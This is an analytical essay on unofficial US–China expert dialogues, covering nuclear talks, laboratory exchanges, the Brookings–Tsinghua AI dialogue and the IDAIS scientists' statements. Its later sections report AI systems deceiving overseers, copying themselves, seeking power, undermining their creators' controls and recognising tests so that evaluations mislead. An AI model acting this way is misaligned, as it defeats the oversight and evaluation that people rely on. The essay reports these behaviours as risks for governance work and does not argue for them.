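Clinton and Jiang Zemin had agreed to official nuclear talks in 1997, but China then proved reluctant. Bush and Hu Jintao agreed to talks again in 2006, when Bush suggested that the commander of the Second Artillery visit his American counterpart and begin a dialogue. In April 2008 the two defence ministries held a single meeting of experts at the Pentagon. They agreed to hold another, but China postponed it that autumn as part of a general suspension of military contacts after the United States decided to sell arms to Taiwan, and nobody revived the plan.

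The Obama administration tried again, inviting China to discuss strategic stability, but by 2013 it had been waiting two years for an answer. As an inducement to talk, it also offered China a detailed briefing on its 2010 nuclear review, but only in an official meeting, and China declined. Washington had little to withhold because anyone could read the unclassified review.

Many Chinese participants promised to recommend official (Track-1) talks after a friendly summit between Obama and Xi Jinping at Sunnylands, California, in 2013. The American organisers were ready to draft an agenda. By 2015 they were openly impatient. Pacific Forum's paper on that February's meeting in Beijing was titled *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations: Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue*. Roberts says it later became clear that the Communist Party had rejected its own experts' apparently unanimous advice. One Chinese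 participant told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

Chinese participants gave several reasons for the refusal. Officials expected the Americans to demand information about China's forces. They also feared that formal talks would make nuclear weapons the centre of the relationship, as they had been for Washington and Moscow. The Americans had meant the Track 1.5 meetings to prepare the way for official talks, but the Chinese side later added that these meetings were going so well that official talks were unnecessary.

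McKeon and Melamed write in *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks* that several presidents tried to engage China on nuclear risks, mostly without success. These attempts included the Trump administration's effort to bring China into arms control negotiations with Russia.

### How the meetings ended

The discussions declined before attendance did. Roberts writes that by 2009 the experts had compiled a long list of misperceptions but found that leaders had no interest in correcting them. Parts of the meetings became repetitive, partly because newcomers needed the basics explained. Still, about 80 people attended the last Beijing meeting, in August 2017, according to Pacific Forum's *A Realistic Way Forward for the US-China Strategic Nuclear Relationship*.

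The Chinese side postponed the 2018 meeting, citing new American sanctions on the Chinese military's weapons department and its chief. No officers from the Rocket Force (formerly the Second Artillery) attended the 2019 meeting in Hawaii, and the Chinese delegation was less senior than before. Yao mentions refused or delayed visas, and harassment at American airports that made participants worry about their safety. The American sponsor gave the Chinese organisers until March 2020 to arrange another meeting in Beijing, and formally ended the series when they did not.

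Some American officials also felt they had to carry out a threat they had made for years, to stop funding Track 1.5 if China kept refusing official talks. The threat was unlikely to work. China valued the meetings, but it valued the secrecy of its arsenal more, and the United States would lose its own best source on Chinese nuclear thinking.

### Whether the dialogues failed

Yao calls the meetings "successful and fruitful" because they built mutual understanding, and says they improved the advice both governments received. At a workshop in 2020, other Chinese participants argued that an unrealistic American wish for official talks had got in the way of something useful. Roberts also says the series succeeded beyond expectations, but lists the failure to start official talks among its disappointments.

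Dunn is less satisfied. He thinks the meetings did too little to stop the two countries sliding towards confrontation, partly because of how the participants worked. They heard parallel American and Chinese briefings on missile defence, for example, but never followed them with a joint study. They also returned to the same complaints instead of building on what they had agreed.

The disagreement is partly about what the meetings were for. Roberts recalls that they began without clearly defined objectives, beyond an ambition to "demystify" each country to the other. Santoro and Gromoll say that the main American aim was to prepare for official talks. The series did well by Roberts's standard but failed by theirs. While the meetings were still going on, Wheeler (2014) concluded in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* that the United States should not expect too much from them, but that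 they were worth continuing.

These assessments all come from the small community that ran or studied such talks, so they are probably somewhat generous. But they give specific evidence that participants learned things. China received more information, though the United States had already published much of it. The Americans received less, but had few other ways to get what they learned. Two years after his first review, Santoro was more doubtful about the value of this knowledge alone. He pointed out that close ties between American and Russian experts had not prevented the collapse of relations between their governments, and thought it would be almost pointless to revive the dialogues without a clear aim of reaching official talks. He recommended giving priority to the hard bilateral questions, while also discussing nuclear security and the spread of weapons to build habits of cooperation.

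### Laboratories, academies and glossaries

Scientists at the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories had earlier come closer to an easy-first strategy. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos laboratory, visited his Chinese counterparts in October 1994. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls advising Washington to include general scientific research from the start, as "always the best place to start to build trust". He hoped to work up to nuclear weapons safety. However, friendly visits did not reveal everything. Hecker learned long afterwards that his hosts' institute had tested a nuclear device during the week he was there.

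The State Department narrowed the US–China lab-to-lab programme to arms control, nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes the programme's main project, a 1998 demonstration near Beijing of sensors, alarms and accounting software for guarding such material. The demonstration went well.

Another apparently harmless proposal met resistance. In 1996 the Americans suggested a joint study of tremors from mining, which would help monitors distinguish such tremors from nuclear tests. One Chinese institute said this was not its field. Another, which had conducted China's nuclear tests, feared that the data would help outsiders calculate the size of past explosions. Its fear was reasonable, because such calculations depend on the local rock, and Hecker relates that Harold Agnew, a former director of Los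 Alamos, had taken rock samples home from the Chinese test site for analysis. AFSA, the American diplomats' association, says in a history of these contacts that information gathered on visits later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely.

The programme collapsed when a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence of the exchanges, maintains that elaborate controls had protected American secrets from the beginning. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky complained that the committee had not weighed the benefits of scientific contact against its harms (Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*). A separate government panel concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage,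 but also noted the potential value of contacts between the laboratories. The modest subject matter could not protect the programme, because the partners were weapons laboratories.

In 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that China would resume the exchanges if an American official stated in writing that the earlier ones had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Ten years later, Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang had proposed starting again with "less sensitive activities". The weapons laboratories have not resumed their programme.

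In the Track 1.5 meetings, American participants argued that working-level cooperation creates confidence that gradually reaches leaders. Chinese participants replied that confidence has to start at the top, and that without it cooperation at lower levels can do harm, as the laboratory exchanges had. The record does not fully support either theory. Years of good relations between experts did not persuade the Communist Party to open official talks, and neither did the agreements between presidents in 1997 and 2006.

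Talks between scientists who ran no government programmes proved more durable. The US National Academies' Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) began meeting the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control (CSGAC) in 1988. The two groups kept meeting after the Cox affair and were still doing so in 2020. They had no joint laboratory projects that a congressional committee could shut down, and their meetings could continue without China agreeing to official talks.

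The scientists also produced an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms, published in 2008. China later led the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty in compiling an official glossary, and American and Chinese experts have since compiled one for AI. China could lead such work without revealing anything about its missiles, so glossaries were a good early subject but a poor test of Chinese intentions. Shared definitions made the later nuclear discussions easier. Santoro adds that experts continued to disagree about some key terms, and that official documents never defined strategic stability.

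### What the dialogues changed

The Track 1.5 meetings survived many smaller shocks before they lost their funding. China rarely cancelled or postponed a meeting before 2018, and the meetings usually went ahead soon after US arms sales to Taiwan, whereas the 2008 sale had stopped the official talks. But they depended on money from one American agency, which wanted a result that China would not give. Nobody else took over the costs, unlike in the South China Sea workshops, where participants did. Some academics still met in Beijing in the autumn of 2019.

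The participants reached harder subjects. They went from disputing the word "deterrence" to rehearsing nuclear crises, and Chinese experts disclosed a debate about their country's central nuclear doctrine. Their progress on arms control is less clear. Santoro and Gromoll noticed a new urgency among the Chinese in 2016 and reported word that China's military was studying how far the United States and Russia would have to cut their arsenals before China joined negotiations. But Roberts, describing the same later years, heard arguments that had not changed since the 1990s.

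Governments adopted very little from the dialogues. Roberts says that American policy did not adapt to what the meetings had revealed. Chinese participants gradually became more receptive to the American idea of strategic stability, but the Trump administration then stopped using it. The five governments' official glossary is a partial exception, though they might have compiled one without the dialogues.

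Official and laboratory cooperation produced the clearest changes in conduct, which were in nuclear security. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved physical protection at 11 facilities with radioactive materials. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. Cooperation on an easy subject thus produced benefits within that subject. Hecker does not know whether China's military nuclear sites adopted the same practices, because the Americans had lost contact with them.

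On nuclear forces, however, China departed from the policy its participants had described, which was to improve the arsenal's quality and avoid a large increase in numbers. In 2021 researchers found more than 100 new missile silos under construction in China's western desert. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) gives an estimate of 600 Chinese warheads, with 1,000 expected by 2030. The experts may well have described the policy accurately at the time, but they did not decide it and could not promise that it would last.

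## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

In 2019, the year of the last American–Chinese nuclear meeting in Hawaii, experts from the two countries began talks on AI in national security. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing organised the talks and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Unlike the nuclear experts, who had spent their first years on definitions, the AI experts started with weapons, and definitions became a separate project only later.

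In the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled that Brookings proposed the dialogue after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, added that the organisers were worried by talk of an AI arms race, which had grown louder after the program AlphaGo beat the best human players of Go. They feared that each country might build up its military AI because the other was doing so, with no channel for explaining its actions. Meserole and his colleagues wanted bilateral talks because they believed that nuclear norms had begun between the two superpowers and then spread.

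Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the first rounds with John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, later took over the American delegation. Two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation, funded the dialogue.

The organisers call the dialogue Track II, but its links to both governments made it closer to Track 1.5 at times. Zhu Qichao, who led the Chinese project team, worked at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, and a researcher from the American National Defense University helped run a session in 2024. The Chinese team list in Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to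 be identified". According to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024), the two think tanks also invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments.

### Fourteen rounds

CISS published short notices about most of the rounds. Together with the participants' own accounts, they give the following agenda.

| Round | Date and place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
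| 1 | October 2019, Beijing | Military AI |
| 2 | February 2020, Munich | Military AI |
| 3 | October 2020, online | Off-limits targets, proportionality, human oversight, training data |
| 4 | April 2021, online | Military AI |
| 5 | October 2021, online | Definitions of military terms; five escalation scenarios |
| 6 | April 2022, online | Autonomous weapons, confidence-building measures, testing standards |
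| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Founding of a terminology working group, among other business |
| 8 | September 2023, Milan | Terminology; drone swarms and language models in military use |
| 9 | February 2024, Munich | The first six glossary terms |
| 10 | June 2024, Bali | 23 terms; AI companies; official talks; a crisis simulation |
| 11 | October 2024, Venice | Catastrophic risks of advanced AI; disinformation |
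| 12 | February 2025, Munich | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | November 2025, Dubai | Risk tiers, loss of control, non-state actors, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | February 2026, Munich | Loss of control, risk tiers, non-state actors, nuclear and biological security |

*Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes the first three rounds. The teams discussed whether some targets, or whole regions, should be off limits to weapons that use AI, and how human oversight and the legal rule of proportionality could prevent unintended escalation. They also discussed whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data, since an attacker could use corrupted data to make a system mistake civilian targets for military ones. Other discussions covered training data more generally and what the two countries should do to build international norms.

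The organisers knew that easier subjects existed. Xiao and Zhu write that agreement on the social governance of AI may be more feasible than agreement on its military uses, but that scholars on both sides thought governing AI weapons was most important. Allen argued against waiting because most of these weapons were still immature in 2020, and he expected governments to become less willing to accept limits once their armed forces had paid for the systems and built them into their plans. This is the argument that postponed issues become harder to settle, applied to a fast-changing technology.

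By the end of 2020 both teams had affirmed the broad principles that AI weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control. The subject was hard, but neither side had to give up much to discuss it, because neither had to reveal a weapons programme or promise to stop one. Each side therefore learned little about the other government's intentions from the early rounds.

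The scenarios were bolder. The first ones CISS reported, in *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V* (2021), were five cases of escalation involving AI, which the teams discussed at the fifth round. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the dialogue's scenarios. In the webinar, she said she thought the first set had already included AI and nuclear use, and that the group had turned out to be ready for it. She was speaking from memory, and a little earlier she had listed nuclear use among the things the group "eventually" discussed. Even if nuclear use came up later, the experts did not wait until they had agreed on a vocabulary.

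Sessions on definitions began at the same fifth round, two years into the dialogue. Participants compared definitions of lethal autonomous weapons at the sixth round and set up a terminology working group at the seventh. The group held its first meeting online in August 2023 (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS Holds the First Meeting of the Terminology Working Group*, 2023). Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the dialogue through the group, said that substantive exchanges between the two countries had become increasingly difficult for a time, and that the work on terms created "conceptual meeting points".

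If Dong is right, the teams turned to the easier subject to get away from harder ones, not to prepare for them. The number of meetings fits this account. Xiao and Zhu say the teams held two dialogues a year even when relations were at their worst, but only three rounds took place in 2022 and 2023 combined. Modest work between rounds may have helped keep the teams together.

### Privacy, memos and games

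The teams agreed not to be very public at first, according to Meserole, who thought that privacy took pressure off the conversations and helped to build trust. CISS posted a notice about the third round in October 2020, and Fu and Allen published their essays that December, after keeping the findings confidential for 14 months. The silence was therefore shorter than the few years Meserole recalled, but the notices revealed little, and the first glossaries came out only in August 2024. The privacy also means that outsiders can rarely tell who persuaded whom.

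Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos explaining how each understood certain topics. Meserole thought the most useful memos were about how AI systems fail. He worried that if American officials believed Chinese engineers did not understand the flaws of military AI, they would expect China to deploy it without proper safeguards. They might then decide that the United States could not accept the delay that safeguards would cause, and Chinese officials could reason the same way. Meserole said the memos undermined this reasoning because each side could see that its counterparts understood the technology.

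Signalling theory helps explain why such a modest exercise could be informative. A government that means to cheat can easily promise restraint, but a team that does not understand how machine learning fails will struggle to explain those failures competently in writing. The memos were therefore good evidence of the experts' knowledge, but much weaker evidence about the people who buy and deploy weapons, who might know or care less.

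Schneider did not name the countries in the scenarios she wrote. Readers could not tell whether the accident had happened to China or the United States, so that the experts could discuss how to respond without defending their own government. The nuclear experts had used invented countries for the same reason. The Americans wrote some of the scenarios and the Chinese wrote others. Schneider found the differences revealing, since each side chose the dangers it feared most.

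The teams also needed invented cases because few real ones existed. Xiao and Zhu list scenarios about autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 8th Round of US-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that an executive from the American AI company Anthropic moderated the session on military scenarios at the 2023 Milan meeting.

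When the experts met in person, they could play games as well as talk. Schneider put Americans and Chinese on the same team to deal with a simulated AI error that threatened to escalate a conventional war. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, learned from the games that AI can give commanders better information faster but also adds uncertainties that can lead to escalation. Lu said almost everyone kept stressing the need for human control.

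That agreement came partly from the design of the games. Schneider chose accidents that neither side would want, and said that one could also design games mainly about competition. Players on the same team with a common problem tend to look for a solution together. They learn less about what would happen if one government saw an advantage in using AI first, or refused to believe that the other's accident was unintentional.

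Meserole also credited dinners and private conversations. The first two rounds took place in person, so the participants already knew one another when the pandemic moved the dialogue online.

### Two glossaries side by side

The working group first planned to write a single glossary. CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42. In September 2023 the experts discussed the 25 overlapping entries and planned to publish a joint text, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). By February 2024 they had changed course. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared definitions their governments' agencies had published, rather than looking for a lowest common denominator.

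Xiao and Zhu wrote in 2024 that the two sides had reached "consensus on 25 terms" but still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. The published definitions differ in many places, so the consensus was probably mostly about which terms to include.

"Meaningful human control" shows how much the definitions can differ. In the American glossary, published by Brookings (2024), the term means that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful, and that developers have designed and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that control is effective. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts note that this is not an official military term and explain it as human confirmation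 at critical points in a mission, such as when verifying a target and before carrying out a strike.

Suppose a commander sends a well-tested drone to search an area that contains only enemy radars and destroy any it finds. This could meet the American definition, because the commander made an informed decision at launch, but it would not meet the Chinese one, because nobody confirms the target before the strike. In a second case, a computer proposes targets and an officer has three seconds to approve each one. A human confirms every strike, as the Chinese wording requires, but the officer does not know enough to satisfy the American definition. Two governments that promised "meaningful human control" could therefore sincerely accuse each other of breaking the promise.

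Neither definition describes official policy. The Americans took theirs from a paper by two scholars, while the Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Chinese glossary quotes a 2022 Chinese government paper that lists five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons, one of which is that nobody can stop the weapon after activating it. A weapon with an off switch would apparently fall outside that category, even if no human confirmed its targets.

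A single definition would have hidden these differences or taken years to negotiate. The teams could finish parallel glossaries because neither side had to concede anything, but this leaves officials without a common text to adopt. Xiao said the official nuclear glossary of the five recognised nuclear powers had encouraged the teams to try.

### From weapons to loss of control

The agenda had begun to change by October 2024, when the experts met in Venice and discussed disinformation and catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including in armed conflict (Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). At the next round, in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks, and each then defined nine of them (Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025)).

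Some of the American definitions differ from ordinary usage. "Existential" risks, for example, include any event that would permanently harm a fifth of the world's population, or make half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even if it would not threaten human extinction.

In Dubai that November, the experts mainly discussed risk tiers, which sort AI dangers into levels so that governments can match precautions to them. They also ran exercises on AI systems that behave inconsistently and on threats from non-state actors such as terrorists (Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025)). In February 2026, more than 40 team members met in Munich, where they returned to loss of control and misuse and also discussed alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI*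 (2026)).

They also had to sort out what "loss of control" meant. The American glossary defines it as a context in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), covers both systems that escape human oversight and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons to extremists. A chatbot that explained to a terrorist how to make a nerve agent would be an example of loss of control under the Chinese definition but not under the American one, because the system did what its user asked. The two problems call for different remedies, so a joint promise to prevent loss of control would need to state whether it covered both.

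The experts also had different expectations about the technology. Ryan Hass of Brookings had the impression that the Chinese participants were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human abilities in all areas. In the January 2025 webinar, Lu doubted that existing methods would lead to it. Xiao replied that scientists in China were fiercely divided on the question. Schneider thought the label mattered less than when leaders came to believe that a machine was good enough to make strategic decisions for them.

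The agenda surely changed partly because AI itself had changed. When the dialogue began, the best-known successes were in narrow tasks such as playing Go, and by 2025 the leading systems were general-purpose models that anyone could use. There was also a political reason. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of CISS argues that nuclear weapons remain too sensitive for much openness. He advises the two governments to build on principles they already share and not to rush into substantive military talks. He sees more room for cooperation on shared dangers, including misuse by terrorists.

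Lu made a related argument from experience with cybersecurity. Governments spent years on norms of responsible behaviour, but without the technology to verify compliance, they mostly accused each other of breaking them. Lu thought AI safety was a better place to start because it was more technical and nobody wanted AI to escape control. This is a reasonable case for starting with technical subjects, but Lu's own dialogue had spent its first years on weapons.

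A ban on helping terrorists make pathogens does not require either army to give anything up. In that respect the dialogue moved towards politically easier topics, whereas an easy-first strategy is meant to lead to harder ones. But the last two rounds also covered the harder topic of AI and nuclear weapons.

### The leaders' statement of 2024

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi stated that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants have presented this as the dialogue's greatest success. Kahl told the webinar that the teams had agreed on the principle before the presidents endorsed it, and were proud of the endorsement. Forrest also made a causal claim, saying that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

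The glossary probably did not lead to the presidents' statement. The teams published it less than three months before the presidents met, neither version has an entry on nuclear command, and the two sides define human control differently. The discussions are a more likely cause. Fu and Allen's 2020 essays did not list nuclear decisions among the points of agreement, but in April 2024, seven months before the statement, Brookings reported a common understanding that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

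The principle was already American policy. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl was then the Pentagon's head of policy. The dialogue may therefore have got the idea from the American government, and not the other way round.

China had made more general statements. Zhu (2021), in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, notes that China's disarmament ambassador submitted a position paper on regulating military AI to a United Nations conference in December 2021. In its 2022 paper, the government said that acceptable autonomous weapons should always remain under human control. Applying that principle to nuclear weapons was a small extension, but the Chinese government had to make it, so any influence the dialogue had would have mattered most in Beijing.

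There was a channel for such influence, because CISS sent reports to Chinese ministries and was chaired by a former vice foreign minister. CISS also says it does research for the foreign ministry. But there is no public evidence that the channel worked, such as a pre-summit report recommending the nuclear principle, or an official who remembered using such a report.

The published Chinese accounts give some reason for doubt. CISS's interim report came out in the same week as the Brookings article and covers the same nine rounds, but it does not mention nuclear weapons. Three weeks later, Xiao and Zhu wrote only that experts on both sides had stressed the role of humans in managing crises. Perhaps the Chinese experts accepted the principle in private but could not say so before their government did. CISS's notice of the 2025 Dubai round describes the discussion of AI and nuclear weapons as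 building on the presidents' consensus, so the leaders may have helped open the subject for the experts as much as the reverse.

The dialogue plausibly helped a little. American officials could learn from it that Chinese specialists did not object to the principle, and Chinese officials that the proposal was not a trap. But the presidents might well have made the same statement without it.

### The talks with Europeans

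CISS ran a similar series with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organisation that mediates in conflicts. Chinese and European experts met four times in 2024 and 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an agenda that came closer to starting with easy topics. The participants began by sorting the risks into categories, moved on to scenarios and finished with confidence-building measures.

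In one scenario, a military AI system that advises commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a threat. The experts considered poor training data and the lack of agreed ways for countries to communicate after an incident as possible causes. Another scenario concerned AI weapons in a land war, and whether the system's designers, its operators or those who supervised its decisions should answer for unintended harm. The participants wanted confidence-building measures to proceed in phases, with priority given to technical faults such as bias and unreliability. They also called for countries to exchange information about serious incidents.

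These experts reached proposals in about a year, while the American–Chinese teams were still discussing confidence-building measures after several years. But the comparison is weak evidence about the order of topics, because China and the European states are not preparing to fight each other, and CISS already had five years of experience with the subject when the European talks began. The proposals are also general. In 2026 the organisers of the European talks were still recommending that officials attend as observers, which the American–Chinese dialogue had already arranged.

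The two series increasingly covered the same topics. In February 2026 the China–Europe dialogue met in Munich the day before the American–Chinese round opened there, and it also discussed the misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors (Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the 5th Round of China-Europe Dialogue on AI* (2026)). Because CISS organises both series, it can carry ideas from one group to the other.

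### The four tests

The dialogue has lasted through the pandemic, two changes of American president and some of the worst years of US–China relations. Private funding helped, because no government agency could end the meetings by cutting off the money, as a Pentagon agency did with the nuclear talks. The teams have not yet had to continue without their donors' support. Xiao said new sanctions made meetings more difficult and political tension had left progress "to some degree limited".

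The talks started with a difficult subject, so it is harder to judge whether they moved on to more difficult ones. The understanding on nuclear weapons was a real advance on the general principles of 2020, but the experts moved slowly on other subjects. In 2020 the Chinese side proposed grading weapons by five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated, and in 2024 Xiao and Zhu were still suggesting exploring such a scale.

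The experts also made little progress on confidence-building measures. In October 2020 they called an AI crisis-management mechanism "imperative", according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds Its Third Session of CHINA-U.S. AI Security Dialogue* (2020). But at the sixth round they concluded that they needed consensus on rules for using autonomous weapons before they could discuss confidence-building measures (Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Round VI of US-China AI Dialogue on Security* (2022)). This order may have been a mistake, because two governments can agree to call each other when a weapon misfires without first agreeing on rules for its use. In 2026 Xiao was still recommending that the two countries strengthen communication about major AI incidents and explore confidence-building measures for military AI.

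Governments may have adopted the nuclear principle from the dialogue, though this is uncertain for the reasons already described. At Bali in June 2024, the experts also recommended that the official AI talks focus on common concerns and include more exchanges between technical specialists (Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024)).

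There is no public evidence that either country has changed its conduct because of the dialogue. Meserole believes the early memos helped people argue against rushing military AI into service, but he did not name a system that anyone delayed or redesigned. Neither government is known to have planned to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, so even the presidents' statement did not stop any known plan. When a journalist at the 2025 webinar asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one in the dialogue could speak for either military, and that the United States had published policies on the subject while the group was still waiting for comparable ones from China.

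## The scientists' dialogues on extreme AI risks

In October 2023, while the Brookings and Tsinghua teams were comparing their first glossary entries, another group of Chinese and Western experts met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. They started with the most alarming subject, declaring that AI might threaten human existence in the coming decades. This was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), an unofficial series that had produced five joint statements by 2026.

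Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names four founders of the dialogues. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which grew out of the research group FAR.AI, organises the meetings.

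### Five red lines

Nineteen people signed the Oxford statement, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of the leading developers. They asked those developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also proposed red lines, meaning AI behaviours or uses that the parties agree must not occur. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. But the signatories did not define any of the red lines.

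They defined it in Beijing five months later, in March 2024. The 24 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, who had led the first Chinese team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research also signed, but nobody from a leading American AI company did. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the five red lines below. The right-hand column adds questions that the wording leaves open.

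| Red line | What the scientists wanted to rule out | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself, or create others at least about as capable, without people explicitly approving and helping | How much human help is enough? |
| Power seeking | Actions by which a system unduly increases its own power and influence | What increase is "undue"? |
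| Weapons | Substantial help to anyone designing weapons of mass destruction, or a breach of the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much help is substantial? |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can, on its own, carry out attacks causing serious financial loss or similar harm | Do a government's own cyber weapons count? |
| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood of crossing the other lines | How can anyone test a system that hides what it can do? |

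Suppose a company lets AI agents write most of the code for its next model, and a manager approves the project but reads little of the code. People have approved the project, but it is unclear whether they have also given the "assistance" that the line requires.

Three of the lines forbid an ability, whether or not a system ever uses it. A model that could carry out a ruinous cyberattack would cross the fourth line even if it had never attacked anyone. Developers could breach this strict standard without noticing.

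The signatories then discussed enforcement at the same meeting. They wanted governments to start registering large training runs immediately and to adopt compatible rules. Access to global markets would depend on passing an international audit of those rules. Developers would have to use tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Diplomats would normally leave such subjects until late in a negotiation. The scientists' agreement does not establish whether states could accept them.

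### Venice and Shanghai

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was mainly about how to tell whether a system was safe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be approaching a red line. A developer would need to do only limited testing on a model below these thresholds, but for a model above them it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design was safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

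The scientists also wanted research into verification methods. Governments would first use these methods to check developers' claims. Later, they might use audits, software records and devices built into AI chips to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. Third, the scientists proposed that national authorities report serious incidents to one another and prepare joint emergency plans.

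Futurism complained that the statement was relatively vague about the risks. The criticism is fair if the Venice text is read alone, but the text refers readers to the Beijing red lines. The plans for institutions were vaguer. The scientists wanted an international body to coordinate national safety authorities but did not say which states would set it up or how it would settle disputes.

The 31 signatories included Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American developer Anthropic, and Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's communications regulator. Ong's participation brought the meeting closer to Track 1.5. The group also asked governments to treat safety as an area of technical cooperation separate from competition over AI capabilities. Supporters of starting with easy topics make much the same request, so the scientists were combining that strategy with their own focus on extreme risks.

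In Shanghai in July 2025, 32 people signed a statement on deception and loss of control. They demanded safety assurance from developers, red lines that the world could verify, and research on systems designed to be safe from the start. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that much of this repeated earlier statements. The new claim was that some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls.

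The Shanghai red lines were to apply to behaviour, whereas those from Beijing had mostly applied to abilities. One possible reason is that abilities are hard to test for when a system can recognise a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model's outputs referred to being tested so often that outside evaluators could not treat its good behaviour as reliable evidence of alignment.

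### London and the turn to non-state actors

The four founders and many other researchers signed the fifth statement after a meeting at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. The English text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is the most detailed of the five on practical measures. Unlike the other four, it is mainly about AI-enabled attacks. The scientists warned that within a year, criminals, terrorists and lone individuals with very limited means would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could carry out before. They expected biological misuse to follow. They mentioned loss of control only at the end, as one of the risks still ahead.

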